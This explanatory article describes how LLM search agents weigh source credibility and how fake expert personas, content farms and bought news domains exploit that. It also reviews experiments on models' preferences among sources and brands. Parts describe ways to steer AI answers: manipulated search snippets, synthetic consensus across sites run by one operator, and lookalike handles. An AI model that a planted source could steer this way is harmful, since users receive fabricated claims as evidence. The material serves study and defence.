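# How language models judge the credibility of sources, including fake authors and content farms

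## What it means for a model to judge a source

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many questions by searching the web. A model used this way is called a search agent. It issues queries, reads the results and writes an answer, often after several rounds. In retrieval-augmented generation, which is simpler, a program fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Either way, the answer depends on which documents the model treats as credible. Source credibility is how much a source deserves to be believed because of who it is, apart from what it claims. A credibility signal is anything a reader takes as evidence of credibility, such as a domain name, a byline, a medical degree, a reference list or a precise percentage.

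Signals of credibility can be false. Content farms, sites that mass-produce pages cheaply to win search traffic or advertising, have published under fake authors with invented portraits and biographies. A model that reads such a page has to judge it from the little information its search tool returns.

### One query, from search to citation

Suppose someone asks a search agent whether cinnamon lowers blood sugar, and the search returns three pages. On the first, a national health agency describes the trial results as mixed and warns readers not to replace their medicine with cinnamon. The second is a content-farm article that claims a 27% drop in eight weeks and links to a shop that sells capsules. Its byline is "Dr. Helen Marwick, endocrinologist", a person who doesn't exist. The third is a forum post by someone who reports lower morning readings after a month of drinking cinnamon tea.

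A model first decides whether to consult any sources. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge, such as the fundamentals of science. If Claude does search, it writes the query before seeing any sources, and the wording affects which ones it finds. A search for "cinnamon blood sugar benefits", for example, is likely to return pages from sellers. A developer can also judge sources on the model's behalf at this stage by listing domains to allow or block. OpenAI accepts up to 100 domains on a list, and one of its sample requests, about a diabetes drug, allows five medical and government sites while blocking Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That allowlist would exclude Dr. Marwick, the forum user and the website of every small clinic before the model read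 anything.

A search engine then ranks the candidates, and the ranking is itself a kind of credibility judgment. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey of how people guard against misinformation, describe one way of producing it: the engine counts the links that point to a page and gives more weight to links from sites that themselves attract many. The model receives the results without the link counts. In Anthropic's tool each result consists of a web address, a title, the date of the last update and the content. No field gives the author or the site's owner. A tool provider could add a reliability label, but labels may not help much. In an experiment in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), marking search results "Low" rather than "High" in reliability reduced the rate at which the model Gemma-4-31B adopted corrupted ones only from 68.4%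 to 63.6%. (Adoption means that the model repeats or recommends a source's claim as its own answer.)

A model often first sees a page as a snippet, a short extract in the search results, which may not match the page itself. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), a study of manipulated search results, includes a test case in which the snippet ranks a supplement called GlucoBalance Pro first, but the page is a neutral article that doesn't mention the product. An agent that read only the snippet would wrongly attribute the recommendation to the page. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can also write code that filters the results before they reach its context window, the text it can take into account at once. A filter that kept only passages about cinnamon could easily remove the "About us" section.

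If the model opens the page, it can also read Dr. Marwick's biography and reference list, but it still can't tell from them whether she exists or who owns the site. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* retrieves a page's full text and extracts text from PDFs, though it can't handle pages that need JavaScript to load their content. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it. *SourceBench* (2026), a benchmark for the quality of the web sources that AI answers cite, has a scoring scale that shows what a proper check would look for. An author earns 5 points for a name with verifiable, linked credentials, 3 for a byline such as "Admin", and 1 for a fake persona or an AI-generated face. Ownership scores highest when the site gives a physical address, a phone number and clear leadership.

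Authors who score 5 and 1 on the author scale can look identical on the page, because a fabricated persona can come with a linked biography and the owner of a content farm can type in any address. To tell them apart, the model has to check elsewhere, such as in a medical register, a database of papers, or other sites that carry the same portrait. Media-literacy teachers call this lateral reading, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers, describes as leaving the page to examine independent evidence.

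When the model combines several pages into one answer, it might write that "endocrinologists report reductions of up to 27%" when the claim came from a single invented doctor. The user then depends on the assistant alone for the claim, the name of the authority behind it and the description of the evidence.

The citation comes last. Anthropic's citations give the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI's give the address, the title and the location, and a separate field lists every address the model consulted, which is often more than it cites. A page can therefore influence an answer without being cited in it. A link to Dr. Marwick's article would be accurate, because the article does contain the 27% figure, but it would be worthless as evidence about cinnamon. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* treats the source marker and the evidence for the claim as things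 a reader must evaluate separately.

### Four kinds of signal

The signals in this example fall into four kinds, which differ in who controls them and in what it would take to confirm them.

| Kind of signal | In the cinnamon example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher or site | The agency's government domain; the farm's medical-sounding name | Ownership records; a history of accurate reporting |
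| Person | "Dr.", "endocrinologist", a portrait, a biography | A medical register; an employer's own staff page |
| Features of the text | "27% in eight weeks"; references; clinical vocabulary | The cited study itself; a check of the figures |
| Agreement among sources | The article and the forum post both report a drop | The origin of each report |

Publisher signals vary most in how hard they are to forge. Governments restrict who may register an address ending in .gov, but anyone can buy one ending in .org or invent a name that sounds like a hospital. Anyone can also claim a personal title. The writer controls every feature of the text, so these features are weak evidence of honesty, although a model can check some of them from the page alone. Agreement between pages can be manufactured by anyone who can publish three of them. This produces synthetic consensus, in which several pages under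 one party's control appear to agree independently.

A language model's response to a source's address is also hard to separate from its response to the text's style. The model has been trained on a great deal of text from well-known sites, and it may recognise the style of an encyclopedia or a tabloid without seeing the address. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media-literacy benchmark for models, notes that this limits its results with synthetic documents, because a model's internal mechanisms may respond to finer details of the text rather than to the address printed with it. An experiment that changes only the address, or only the style, may therefore measure just part of the effect.

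### What research on human readers found

Hovland and Weiss (1951) isolated the effect of a source's name in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave students in a Yale history course identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether an atomic submarine was feasible yet, was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper Pravda for others. Beforehand, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated Pravda trustworthy. Across four topics, the net share of cases in which students moved toward the article's position was 23.0% under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted ones. Students in the two conditions did about equally well on a quiz about the facts in the articles (84.0% and 81.5% correct), so the name affected whether they accepted the content but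 had little effect on how much they learned.

Four weeks later, the gap had disappeared. Net agreement had fallen to about 12% for trusted names and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop connecting a message with the source that had made them reject it. The main analysis included only 61 students. On one topic, the future of movie theaters, the distrusted name was slightly more persuasive from the start.

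Hovland and Weiss mention that some of their sources were fictitious. These were probably the "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine" and the bulletin of a planning board, since Oppenheimer and *Fortune* magazine were real and the four distrusted sources appear to have been real too. More than 80% of the students rated each of those two trustworthy, so it seems a plausible name could earn trust even when the publication didn't exist.

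Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, studied how people come to believe computers and described four kinds of credibility, which also apply when a model is the reader. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions; Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* gives a domain name ending in .org as a web example. Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through prizes, titles or links from other sites. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, such as the look of a page, and experienced credibility comes from first-hand dealings over time. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used the ideas of presumed and reputed credibility to test 13 language models, most of which preferred institutions to individuals. A search agent relies on these two kinds more than a person would, because it commonly sees text without layout and, unless a developer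 has given it a memory, begins each conversation with no record of how a site's earlier claims turned out.

Sperber and colleagues draw a different distinction, between vigilance toward the source (whom to believe) and vigilance toward the content (what to believe). A reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and both qualities depend on the topic and the occasion. In their example, Joan is generally reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she has one to sell. Vigilance toward the content is largely a matter of checking a new claim against what one already believes. When a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, the listener has to either revise the belief or trust the source less. Models face the same problem in a knowledge conflict, when retrieved documents disagree with each other or with what the model learned in training. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust,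 but Don't Verify*, applied the distinction to six models and found that the models could often spot impossible statistics when reading a single source, but seldom used that ability when weighing four sources together.

### A yardstick for rational weighting

To say that a model trusts a source too much or too little, one needs an idea of the right amount. Probability theory supplies one. Write the belief in a claim as odds, so that even odds mean 50%. On hearing a source assert the claim, a rational reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

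likelihood ratio = P(source asserts the claim, if it is true) ÷ P(source asserts the claim, if it is false)

If a source asserts a claim 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, its assertion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Even odds become 4 to 1, or a belief of 80%. If the initial belief were 10%, the same source would raise it only to about 31%.

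Both of Sperber's conditions affect this ratio. An incompetent source is as likely to assert the claim when it is false as when it is true, and so is a dishonest source that always asserts whatever sells capsules. In both cases the ratio is 1, and the reader's belief should not change, however impressive the page looks. An honest but weak source has a ratio slightly above 1. The forum user's morning readings might well have dropped without the tea, so the ratio for that post might be around 1.2.

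We can multiply the ratios of agreeing sources only if the sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one source's assertion tells us nothing more about another's. Three independent sources with a ratio of 4 give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. Three copies of one source still give 4 to 1, because once the first had appeared, the other two would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Sperber and colleagues likewise argue that wide acceptance of an idea is no good reason to accept it unless people came to hold it independently. Models do not reliably follow this rule. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, merely repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference.

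Forgery changes the signal's likelihood ratio. Suppose half the pages with an endocrinologist's byline are forgeries that assert the claim whether or not it is true. The other half are genuine, and assert it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A page with the byline then asserts the claim with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio falls from 4 to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a reader who started at even odds should give the claim a 60% chance of being true.

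Even a small share of forgeries lowers the ratio sharply. It falls to about 2.9 when one page in ten is forged and to about 2.1 when one in four is. Genuine sources are valuable because they seldom assert false claims, which keeps the denominator small. Even a few forged pages that always assert them raise it considerably. If three pages carry this byline and each independently has an even chance of being forged, together they justify about 77% confidence in the claim, compared with 98.5% if there were no forgery. If one operator runs all three, the figure stays at 60%, the same as for a single page.

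Nobody knows these probabilities for real pages, so we can't use the yardstick to score a single answer exactly. But it does give the direction and rough size of a good adjustment. Copies should add nothing, a signal should count for less as faking it becomes more common, and an improbable claim should need more support than a probable one.

### Two opposite errors

A reader can give a source too much weight or too little. Tseng and Fogg call believing a source that is not credible the gullibility error, and rejecting one that is credible the incredulity error. A model that repeats Dr. Marwick's 27% commits the gullibility error. The incredulity error is harder to notice. Suppose the best evidence on cinnamon is on a regional hospital pharmacist's plain web page, which has no portrait, no famous institution and no links from other sites. A model that dismisses the page stays at 50% when it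 should have moved to 80%, and its user gets a vaguer answer without learning why.

Suspicion also helps forgers. If a model trusts only sources that offer credentials, statistics and references, forgers have every reason to supply them, while small honest publishers often haven't thought to. The model may then reject the pharmacist and trust Dr. Marwick.

Some general discounting is still rational. A reader who cannot tell forged bylines from real ones should give them all the ratio of 1.5, which will be too trusting toward half of them and too harsh toward the rest. Only better information can reduce these errors. If checking the medical register separated the two groups perfectly, the ratio would return to 4 for the genuine doctors and drop to 1 for the invented ones. This is selective discounting, which means trusting bad sources less while trusting good ones as much as before. Blanket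 scepticism is a poor substitute because it lowers trust in both. Pradhan and Goley got blanket scepticism when they told models to verify statistics, since every model that came to trust the impossible figures less also came to trust valid ones less.

Tseng and Fogg observed in 1999 that schools and other institutions taught people to avoid gullibility, but no outside group was trying to reduce incredulity. A test of language models can easily have the same imbalance. If every doubtful page in the test is a forgery, a model that rejects everything gets a perfect score. The test therefore also needs to include sound pages from obscure publishers and count rejecting them as a failure.

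## How fake authors and content farms are built

The live web has many fake experts like Dr. Marwick, the invented endocrinologist in the cinnamon example. *Named* (Waugh, 2026), published in January 2026 by Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, lists more than 50 experts who apparently do not exist. They had featured more than 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles. One of them, a psychiatrist called Barbara Santini who supposedly worked for a sex-toy retailer, had appeared in the British media dozens of times. Press Gazette also traced more than 500 stories in major news brands to press releases from one company, MyJobQuote, that contained fake or misleading comment. Publishers have deleted many of those stories, but far from all, and a search agent can still retrieve the others. In July, *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI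 deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) added three other widely published experts who appear not to exist.

### The parts of a fabricated persona

*Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) describes "Dr. Eleni Nicolaou", a supposed art therapist from Cyprus who appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months. Forbes quoted her on home offices, Tom's Guide on morning sunlight and Parade on how to retire. Her stated job was "expert in residence" at Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Press Gazette's analysis suggested that AI had produced her portrait and much of her output, and its reporter could not verify that she exists. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with people to quote, removed her after her details turned out to be false.

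A fake author's name is easy to invent, and a common one is hard to check. A search for "Katherine Chen" or "Michael Harrison", two invented authors who appear below, will return many real people, so failing to find the right one is weak evidence that the author doesn't exist.

A fake author's portrait is also cheap. In an investigation of AdVon, a company that supplied product recommendations to publishers, the technology news site Futurism found the face of "Damon Ward", a fake Sports Illustrated writer, for sale on a site that sells AI-generated headshots (downes.ca reproduces part of the text). A reverse image search can catch a purchased or stolen picture like this one, but a newly generated face has no earlier copies to find. Science Feedback's *Slay News' Frank Bergman isn't a real person* describes another test, in which fact-checkers overlaid the portraits of a site's four authors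 and found that the eyes tended to line up, a trait of some face generators. Other generators don't leave that trace. An AI-made portrait is weak evidence that an author is fake in any case, because real people use them too, and a search agent that receives only text never sees it.

Biographies are easier to check because they name third parties. *Space Daily*, a space news site, described its author "Dr. Katherine Chen" as a former systems engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who had worked on deep-space missions for fifteen years. It listed "Dr. James Whitfield" as a researcher in aerospace medicine at the European Space Agency. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, asked both agencies about them. ESA replied that it had no record of Whitfield working there. NASA declined to comment, though its website doesn't mention a Katherine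 Chen. An employer's answer is strong evidence, but most search agents can't send an email and wait for a reply. Public registers are quicker to check where they exist. Doctors must be registered to practise in Britain, so anyone could have looked up a psychiatrist like Santini, but anyone there may use the title "nutritionist".

A useful check is to try to hire the person, because working professionals have to let clients find them, while an invented expert only needs to be found by journalists. Press Gazette gave particular weight to the lack of any way to book the experts promoted by MyJobQuote and two related companies. Nicolaou had no visible practice either.

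One person can create several social profiles that look like independent confirmation. Nicolaou's accounts on Facebook and LinkedIn all led back to her page at Davincified. When several profiles depend on one commercial site, they confirm only that the site's owner, or someone helping the owner, can create accounts.

The most valuable part of a persona is its quotations in real outlets. A journalist asks a response service for an expert, an agency emails a quotation, and the published article gives the persona's name and title. The next journalist searches for the name and finds that article. After thirty articles, the persona seems to have passed thirty editorial checks, although each editor may have relied on the earlier ones. By the previous section's reasoning about independent sources, the thirty appearances together are only slightly better evidence than the first. Some response services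 try to screen out fake applicants. Pressflow, for example, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge because it doubted they were authentic.

Scholarly records can also contain planted material. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the operators of a Russian-linked campaign that OpenAI and Meta disrupted in 2026 tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting platforms. Searching for exposés of a source helps, but finding none is weak evidence that the source is genuine. Ponsford (2026), in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, reports that a false copyright claim hid Press Gazette's own coverage of Clickout Media, a company discussed below.

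### Buying a site with a good name

An operator who starts from nothing has to invent a publication as well as its authors, so it is easier to buy an existing publication. *An Entire "Local Newspaper" Just Shut Down* (Harrison Dupré) reports that the *South Florida Standard*, a self-described local newspaper invented with a staff of entirely fake writers, closed after reporters exposed it. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media, which owns *Space Daily*, buys publications with an established specialty, such as space travel, parenting or business news, and fills them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by Futurism's count. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network, which outsiders can't readily verify.

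*Space Daily* had been running for over three decades, and Futurism put its traffic under the new owner at about ten million page views a month. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* reports that the company used more than 50 author personas across its network, many with fabricated credentials. Brown Brothers admitted that before May 2026 it had used bylines "that did not identify real people", some with false credentials, and said it had stopped. The Global Investigative Journalism Network found that it still published AI-generated stories after that, under "editorial team" bylines or the names of real people, at a pace inconsistent with genuine authorship.

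A purchase of this kind defeats any check based on a domain's age or reputation. Age is a sensible signal when content farms use new, disposable addresses, because an honest publisher has usually been around longer. But a buyer gets thirty years of history on the day of the sale, all of it built by former staff who no longer decide what the site publishes. Old links from other sites still raise its search ranking, and lists of reliable publishers may still include the title. A language model that learned the site's reputation from text written before the sale will apply it to articles written afterwards.

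After the sale, a careful reader could look for a jump in output from a few articles a day to hundreds, or for a change of subject. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the pink slime researchers become the pink slime* found that *Indian Defence Review*, once the site of a peer-reviewed journal about the Indian military, now covers signs of Atlantis and how to clean windows. Ownership records are the most direct check, and *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) already lists the titles that Futurism could link to the company. A search agent that saw only one page of *Space Daily* would have had none of this information.

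Operators can get a similar benefit more cheaply by registering an address that a legitimate owner has let lapse. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that one group built more than 200 AI-generated sites, many on such domains. The Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* recounts that Knibbs, a WIRED reporter, had earlier found an entrepreneur in Serbia who ran over 2,000 revived sites, including the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily* and a former Vatican website. A fully expired domain usually gets a new creation date when someone registers it again, so checking the registration record may catch it, but a domain bought from its owner keeps the original date.

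### Four ways a byline can mislead

A "fake author" can mean several things, and a check that exposes one may miss another.

| Case | What is real | What is false | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | Perhaps the company behind the name | The person and all credentials | A register, an employer, an attempt to book |
| Real person, overstated or unrelated expertise | The identity | The claim to know this subject | Qualifications and past work in the field |
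| Real writer's name reused | The writer and the career | The authorship | The writer's own word; employment dates |
| Persona in an influence campaign | Sometimes the facts and arguments | The author and the hidden sponsor | Account locations; a platform's investigation |

Press Gazette limited its January list to people who apparently don't exist, leaving out the many real people who lack the knowledge they claim. A search will find those real people, and the register may even confirm a degree, so the remaining check is whether the degree is relevant to the claim. Even if Nicolaou existed, training in art therapy wouldn't qualify her to explain how sunlight affects energy levels.

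Reusing a real writer's byline gets past checks on whether the author exists and has relevant expertise. Ben Touati worked for Clickout Media, a search-marketing company that had bought a number of publications, until he lost his job in March 2026. Press Gazette later found 28 casino articles under his name on the German-language sites of *Esports Insider*, last updated between 15 May and 14 July. *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer's byline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an openly AI-drafted summary of that investigation, quotes Touati as saying "I never wrote or touched any of it". He says the company had revoked his access on 9 March. Clickout says it doesn't own *Esports Insider*, though several employees told Press Gazette that it ran the site. The update dates alone don't show when the articles were first written, so the evidence that Touati didn't write them is mainly his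 own account. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) had already reported a similar episode in July, in which the articles stayed online but later carried another person's name.

In *An AI slop farm stole my identity*, Kayser-Bril (2025) explains that content farms take the identities of real journalists to improve their chances with recommendation algorithms. In August 2025, Kayser-Bril, a journalist, found a profile under his own name on a website he had never heard of. Another site, *Sriwijaya News*, credited the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour with dozens of articles a day, on subjects from soccer to Bitcoin prices. A model could notice such implausible output from the author's page alone.

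### The journalists of "Bogus Bylines"

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed an Iran-based operation that the company called "Bogus Bylines". The operation had used seven fictitious authors to place almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT a draft and asked it to assess the text against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. They approved the suggested changes and then requested a covering email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a professional biography for "Michael Harrison", who had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook.

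An opinion column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and didn't verify the author because he knew and trusted PeaceVoice, which was itself unaware of the deception. Hoskins also posted in the community section of *Daily Kos*, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts beforehand, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A model that treats everything on a news site's domain as the work of its newsroom would fail to distinguish these unreviewed posts from articles an editor had accepted.

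Some of the personas could be checked. Hoskins claimed to be an American freelance writer, but transparency information on his social media accounts pointed to Iran. The name "Michael Harrison" had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Checking the claims in the articles would have been less useful because, as Mina points out, the articles could make legitimate criticisms of American or Israeli policy while hiding who had commissioned them.

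OpenAI described the operation as consistent with a commercial actor running a campaign for hire, but it could not identify that actor and did not attribute the operation to the Iranian government. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the impact at 4 on a scale of 1 to 6, on which few campaigns score above 2. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the articles often drew few comments or reactions, though one outlet that ran them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

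The same report exposed a Russian operation, which OpenAI rated 5, that would have been harder to detect by checking authors, because real people produced most of its content. It ran a supposed think tank in Latin America under an invented leader, "Mia Clark", but recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they worked for.

### What pays for it

Sites funded by advertising can make money by publishing large numbers of cheap articles. If a page earns $5 per thousand views, an article that costs $100 to commission needs 20,000 views to break even, while one that costs five cents to generate needs only ten. At that price, a site can profit even if readers never come back or believe what it publishes. The operators of the 200 sites on Axios's list left their prompts exposed in the pages' code. They had instructed the model to open with "the most sensational or shocking points"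 and to make photographs look as if a real person had taken them on a phone. Researchers at the ad-verification firm DoubleVerify, quoted in Mediaweek's *Inside AutoBait*, estimate that the network draws tens of millions of ad impressions a month.

Affiliate sales pay more per reader. A casino may give the referring site a share of what a customer loses, so a high place in search results for a gambling query is worth a lot. Press Gazette reported that *Gambling Insider*, a trade title associated with Clickout, may have cost as much as £14 million. Clickout's legal entity, Finixio, reported revenue of £40 million in 2024 but only £1.97 million for the year to September 2025. The later accounts show that Finixio had terminated all its employees at the end of 2024, so the lower figure may not reflect what the sites now earn.

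Most invented experts are created to get links to a website. A retailer can get its "resident psychiatrist" into the papers by sending a few emails, and the resulting newspaper links raise its search ranking. Other personas promote a product directly. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets* that Press Gazette questioned the existence of four freelance financial journalists who had promoted particular crypto coins in outlets such as Forbes and HuffPost.

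Google's guidance gives operators a further reason to invent credentials. Since December 2022, Google has instructed the contractors who rate its search results to consider the experience, expertise, authoritativeness and, above all, trustworthiness behind a page. A byline with a doctorate is an easy way to fake experience and expertise. In March 2024 Google also banned "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Enforcement has been uneven. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that most of Brown Brothers' traffic seemed to come from Google, and that its titles often filled the top of Google News' "For You" tab. Google seemed to take no lasting action until Futurism published its investigation. By 30 September Brown Brothers had halted publication, at least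 temporarily.

The newest incentive is visibility in AI answers. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French, which copy or rewrite real journalism to rank in Google's Discover feed and in AI search. A site that relies on advertising gains little if the assistant answers the question and the user never clicks, but a seller of capsules or paint kits still gains if the answer names the product. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites Manach found, an average of more than 25 each, so three sites retrieved by a search agent could all belong to the same operator.

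## Which publishers and sites models prefer

Buying an old title such as *Space Daily* helps its owner in AI answers only if models treat text differently because of the name on the page. Citation counts suggest that they might. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compares news sites' traffic with their citations by seven AI systems, and reports that in 67% to 86% of countries the systems cite a narrower set of outlets than audiences visit. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that a few outlets receive most of the citations in AI search, and that citations are most concentrated for OpenAI's models.

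Counts like these don't explain why models cite an outlet often. Its articles may be better, or the search engine may have returned little else. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that search engines built for AI agents typically return fewer than 30 results, often from a few domains, and that the favoured domains differ between platforms. Source preference is a model's tendency to favour information because of the source named. To measure it, an experimenter has to hold the content fixed and change only the name.

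### Invented facts from invented sources

In January 2026, Schuster and colleagues ran such an experiment with facts that no model could have learned in training. A typical question concerns Sarah Kim, a fictional small business owner. The model sees two tables about her that differ only in her date of birth, 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other, and must answer A or B. The researchers built 7,440 such conflicts and showed each pair of tables in both orders, because many models favour one position regardless of content. Using tables instead of prose removed any influence of writing style.

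The sources were fictional too, so a model's opinion of a particular newspaper couldn't affect the result. One table might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other from a newspaper in an invented town, a private person with a common name, or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. Schuster and colleagues then compared the probability of answer A with and without the sources:

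source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

If naming the sources raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.70, the preference for A's source is +0.20. Expressed as odds, as in the first section, this is a change from 1:1 to 7:3, so the model treats A's source as about 2.3 times as strong as B's.

The measure can understate a preference when a model has a strong position bias. Suppose a model gives the first table a probability of 0.90 whatever it contains. The same relative trust then moves that probability by only about 0.08, averaged over both orders, because probabilities near 0 or 1 move less than those in the middle. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, which fits this pattern.

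All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Among named sources, the models overall preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The size of these preferences varied. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, having a source mattered far more than which source it was. A government agency had an advantage of about 30 percentage points over no source, but only 3.4 over a social media user.

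The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels. In 11 models, it also stayed the same when they added a third answer, "Can't be answered". That would have been the right answer when neither table had a source, but most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2 7B gave it a probability of 0.2%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50% (59.4%).

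Every model also tended to prefer a newspaper with a high circulation figure beside its name, and a social media user with many followers. To check that the models weren't just responding to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. Most models also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the person or building in question.

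Much of this preference is sensible. The two dates of birth are equally plausible, so the source is the only evidence, and a civil registry ought to know when someone was born. But no ranking of source types can be right for every question. The students in 1951 trusted Oppenheimer, an individual, more than *Pravda*, a newspaper. Schuster and colleagues also point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that a member of a marginalised group may be more credible than the official account. The preference also didn't reliably hold when the less credible claim was repeated. And the models preferred the registry even though its town doesn't exist, so a plausible name can be enough to produce the preference.

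### The same content under different brands

Tests with invented names show how models treat different kinds of source, but not whether they prefer particular real ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real news outlets, scientific publications and online shops. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1-Mini, so all were small or old by December 2026 standards.

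For news, the researchers generated two articles with the same information in different words, attached an outlet's name to each, and asked the model which it would publish. For research, they used two paraphrases of one abstract, and for shopping, they used the same product listing twice. They repeated this for every pair of brands and calculated the share of comparisons that each brand won. If the model chose on content alone, each brand would win about half.

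Many brands won far more or far less than half of their comparisons, particularly in news and with the larger models. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the brands in a similar order. The preferences depended on the subject. BestBuy, an electronics retailer, won 97% of its comparisons when the product was electronic and only 51% when it was a grocery item. Preferences among scientific journals also varied by subject, so these models had evidently learned something about what each brand is good at.

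Khan and colleagues then used real articles. AllSides, a website that compares political coverage, groups articles on the same event from outlets it classes as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. For each of 3,855 events, a model playing a news editor had to choose one of the three articles. In one condition it saw only headlines and text. In another it also saw the outlets' names. In others the researchers swapped the names, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

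Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed the choices again. Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than others even with the names hidden, and showing the names widened the gap. But when the same articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, the models often chose them. Some of what earlier research described as a preference for left-leaning views may therefore be a preference for certain outlets. The smaller models chose left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about equally.

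The swap shows that the name had an effect, but not that the effect was irrational. A reader who has found one newspaper more accurate than another has good reason to consider the name on an article, and the model could not detect the swap.

Most of the models tested ranked an outlet similarly whether they saw its name, web address or social media handle, as long as these looked alike. When they looked different, a model could fail to recognise a reputable outlet. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck and 51% when it saw the address of the same account, which is almost no advantage over an average outlet.

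Khan and colleagues see a risk of impersonation. If a model judges handles by how closely they resemble a famous name, it might trust a stranger's handle containing the full name more than the real organisation's abbreviated one. They didn't test forged handles, so how often this would work is unknown.

### Stated and revealed preferences

The sources a model says it trusts (its stated preference) often differ from the ones it favors when choosing between actual claims (its revealed preference). An auditor can learn the stated preference more easily, by asking the model.

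Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?", without giving them any tables to judge. They tested 15 contrasts, such as a newspaper against a private person, which gave 195 combinations of model and contrast. In 139, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as the one it had shown when resolving conflicts, but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, had favored younger people over older ones in their choices, but named older people as more credible when asked. The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their choices.

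The gap between how models rank brands and how they choose between them was wider still in some of Khan and colleagues' tests. They measured the standard deviation of the brands' winning percentages, which is zero when every brand wins half its comparisons and about 29 percentage points when a model follows one strict ranking. For Ministral-8B, it was 28.8 when the model ranked 70 online shops, but 0.4 when it chose between identical products from those shops. GPT-4.1-Mini had a smaller gap, with a standard deviation of 29.0 when it ranked news outlets and 18.1 when it chose between articles.

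Ministral-8B may have had preferences that its habit of choosing by position hid. A model that always picks the first of two identical products will have a spread of zero, like a model with no preferences, because each shop comes first half the time.

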